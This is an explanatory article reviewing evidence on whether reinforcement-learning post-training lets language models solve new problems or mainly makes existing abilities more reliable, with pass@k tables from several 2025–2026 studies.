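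| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given many attempts at a 30-problem competition, the original model could solve 23 problems and the trained model could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses can inflate such counts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. Of the 25 problems the original model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one valid solution. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger teacher did better than the model it was trained from at every number of attempts.

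AlphaGo Zero improved from random play without any such limit. Yue and colleagues suggest that the difference is the number of possible actions. Language has too many to explore from scratch, so training has to start from a pretrained model, whose existing tendencies then determine which actions it tries.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du that matched the results of reinforcement learning by resampling from the original model, without any training. In the training project described in *What Broke & Why*, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run.

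*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 original models with their released versions on three agent benchmarks. At 128 attempts, the released version gained less from repeated attempts in 36 of the 42 cases, by the paper's measure. Agent tasks might have been an exception, since pretraining data contain few examples of using tools over many turns. The table shows how Gemma 4 31B's results changed on WebShop, the simulated online shop.

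| Result over 128 attempts | Original model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The original model overtook the released one after about three attempts. This comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the released models had also gone through supervised and other training. The original models also used a simple prompt and a more lenient command parser, which helped them but made the released models worse. An agent buying something for a user usually gets one attempt, so the loss over several attempts may matter less than the gain in reliability. The loss matters more for further training, which needs occasional successes to build on. Oh and colleagues reduced it by sampling more randomly on hard tasks and less randomly on easy ones, which also improved single-attempt accuracy.

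The main early counterevidence came from ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. It reported that a model trained for much longer, on varied tasks and with periodic resets of the reference model, solved problems that the original model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that its project never tested this method.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives clearer evidence from a controlled experiment. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pretrained a small transformer on a puzzle in which short strings contract to single letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens to solve the harder problems.

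The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had invented valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them across problems. Easier problems that fitted the limit made up 60% of the training set, so the model had successes to learn from at the start.

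Training only on successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt may include an invalid step, and this method trains the model to repeat it. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and the same invalid step appears in one success and five failures. Before scaling, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the step's total advantage is 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5 and it becomes less likely.

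The result also held when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved these circuits in 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required. However, these problems were hard because of the length limit, and the model's gain was a shorter procedure. The starting model might have solved many of them with more room to write.

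AI systems also settled long-standing mathematical problems in 2026. For example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). No human solution existed to copy, so human demonstrations don't limit what a model can find. However, such results don't show which part of training produced them.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences between starting models. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All versions then underwent the same reinforcement learning on problems that required both operations. The table gives the percentage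 of new problems solved in one attempt, with the figure for 64 attempts in brackets.

| Model | Combined examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| | 100 | 6.4 (18.0) | 45.2 (48.2) |
| | 300 | 75.1 (89.3) | 98.8 (100) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| | 100 | 4.6 (7.3) | 31.1 (32.2) |
| | 300 | 19.2 (53.3) | 86.8 (97.1) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 (0) | 47.6 (50.0) |
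| | 100 | 54.8 (63.3) | 97.9 (99.1) |
| | 300 | 96.0 (98.7) | 98.9 (99.8) |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but never produced a complete solution, so they never earned a reward. After training on a hundred examples, they occasionally produced one, and reinforcement learning then increased even the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. When a model already solved most problems, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. Gemma apparently solved just enough problems before reinforcement learning to learn from them, which would explain why it appears to be an exception. Its training logs showed that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

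Cai and colleagues applied a similar idea to competition mathematics. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method combines imitation and reward, but the teacher supplied only a few solutions that the model was unlikely to find, and the rest of the training was reinforcement learning.
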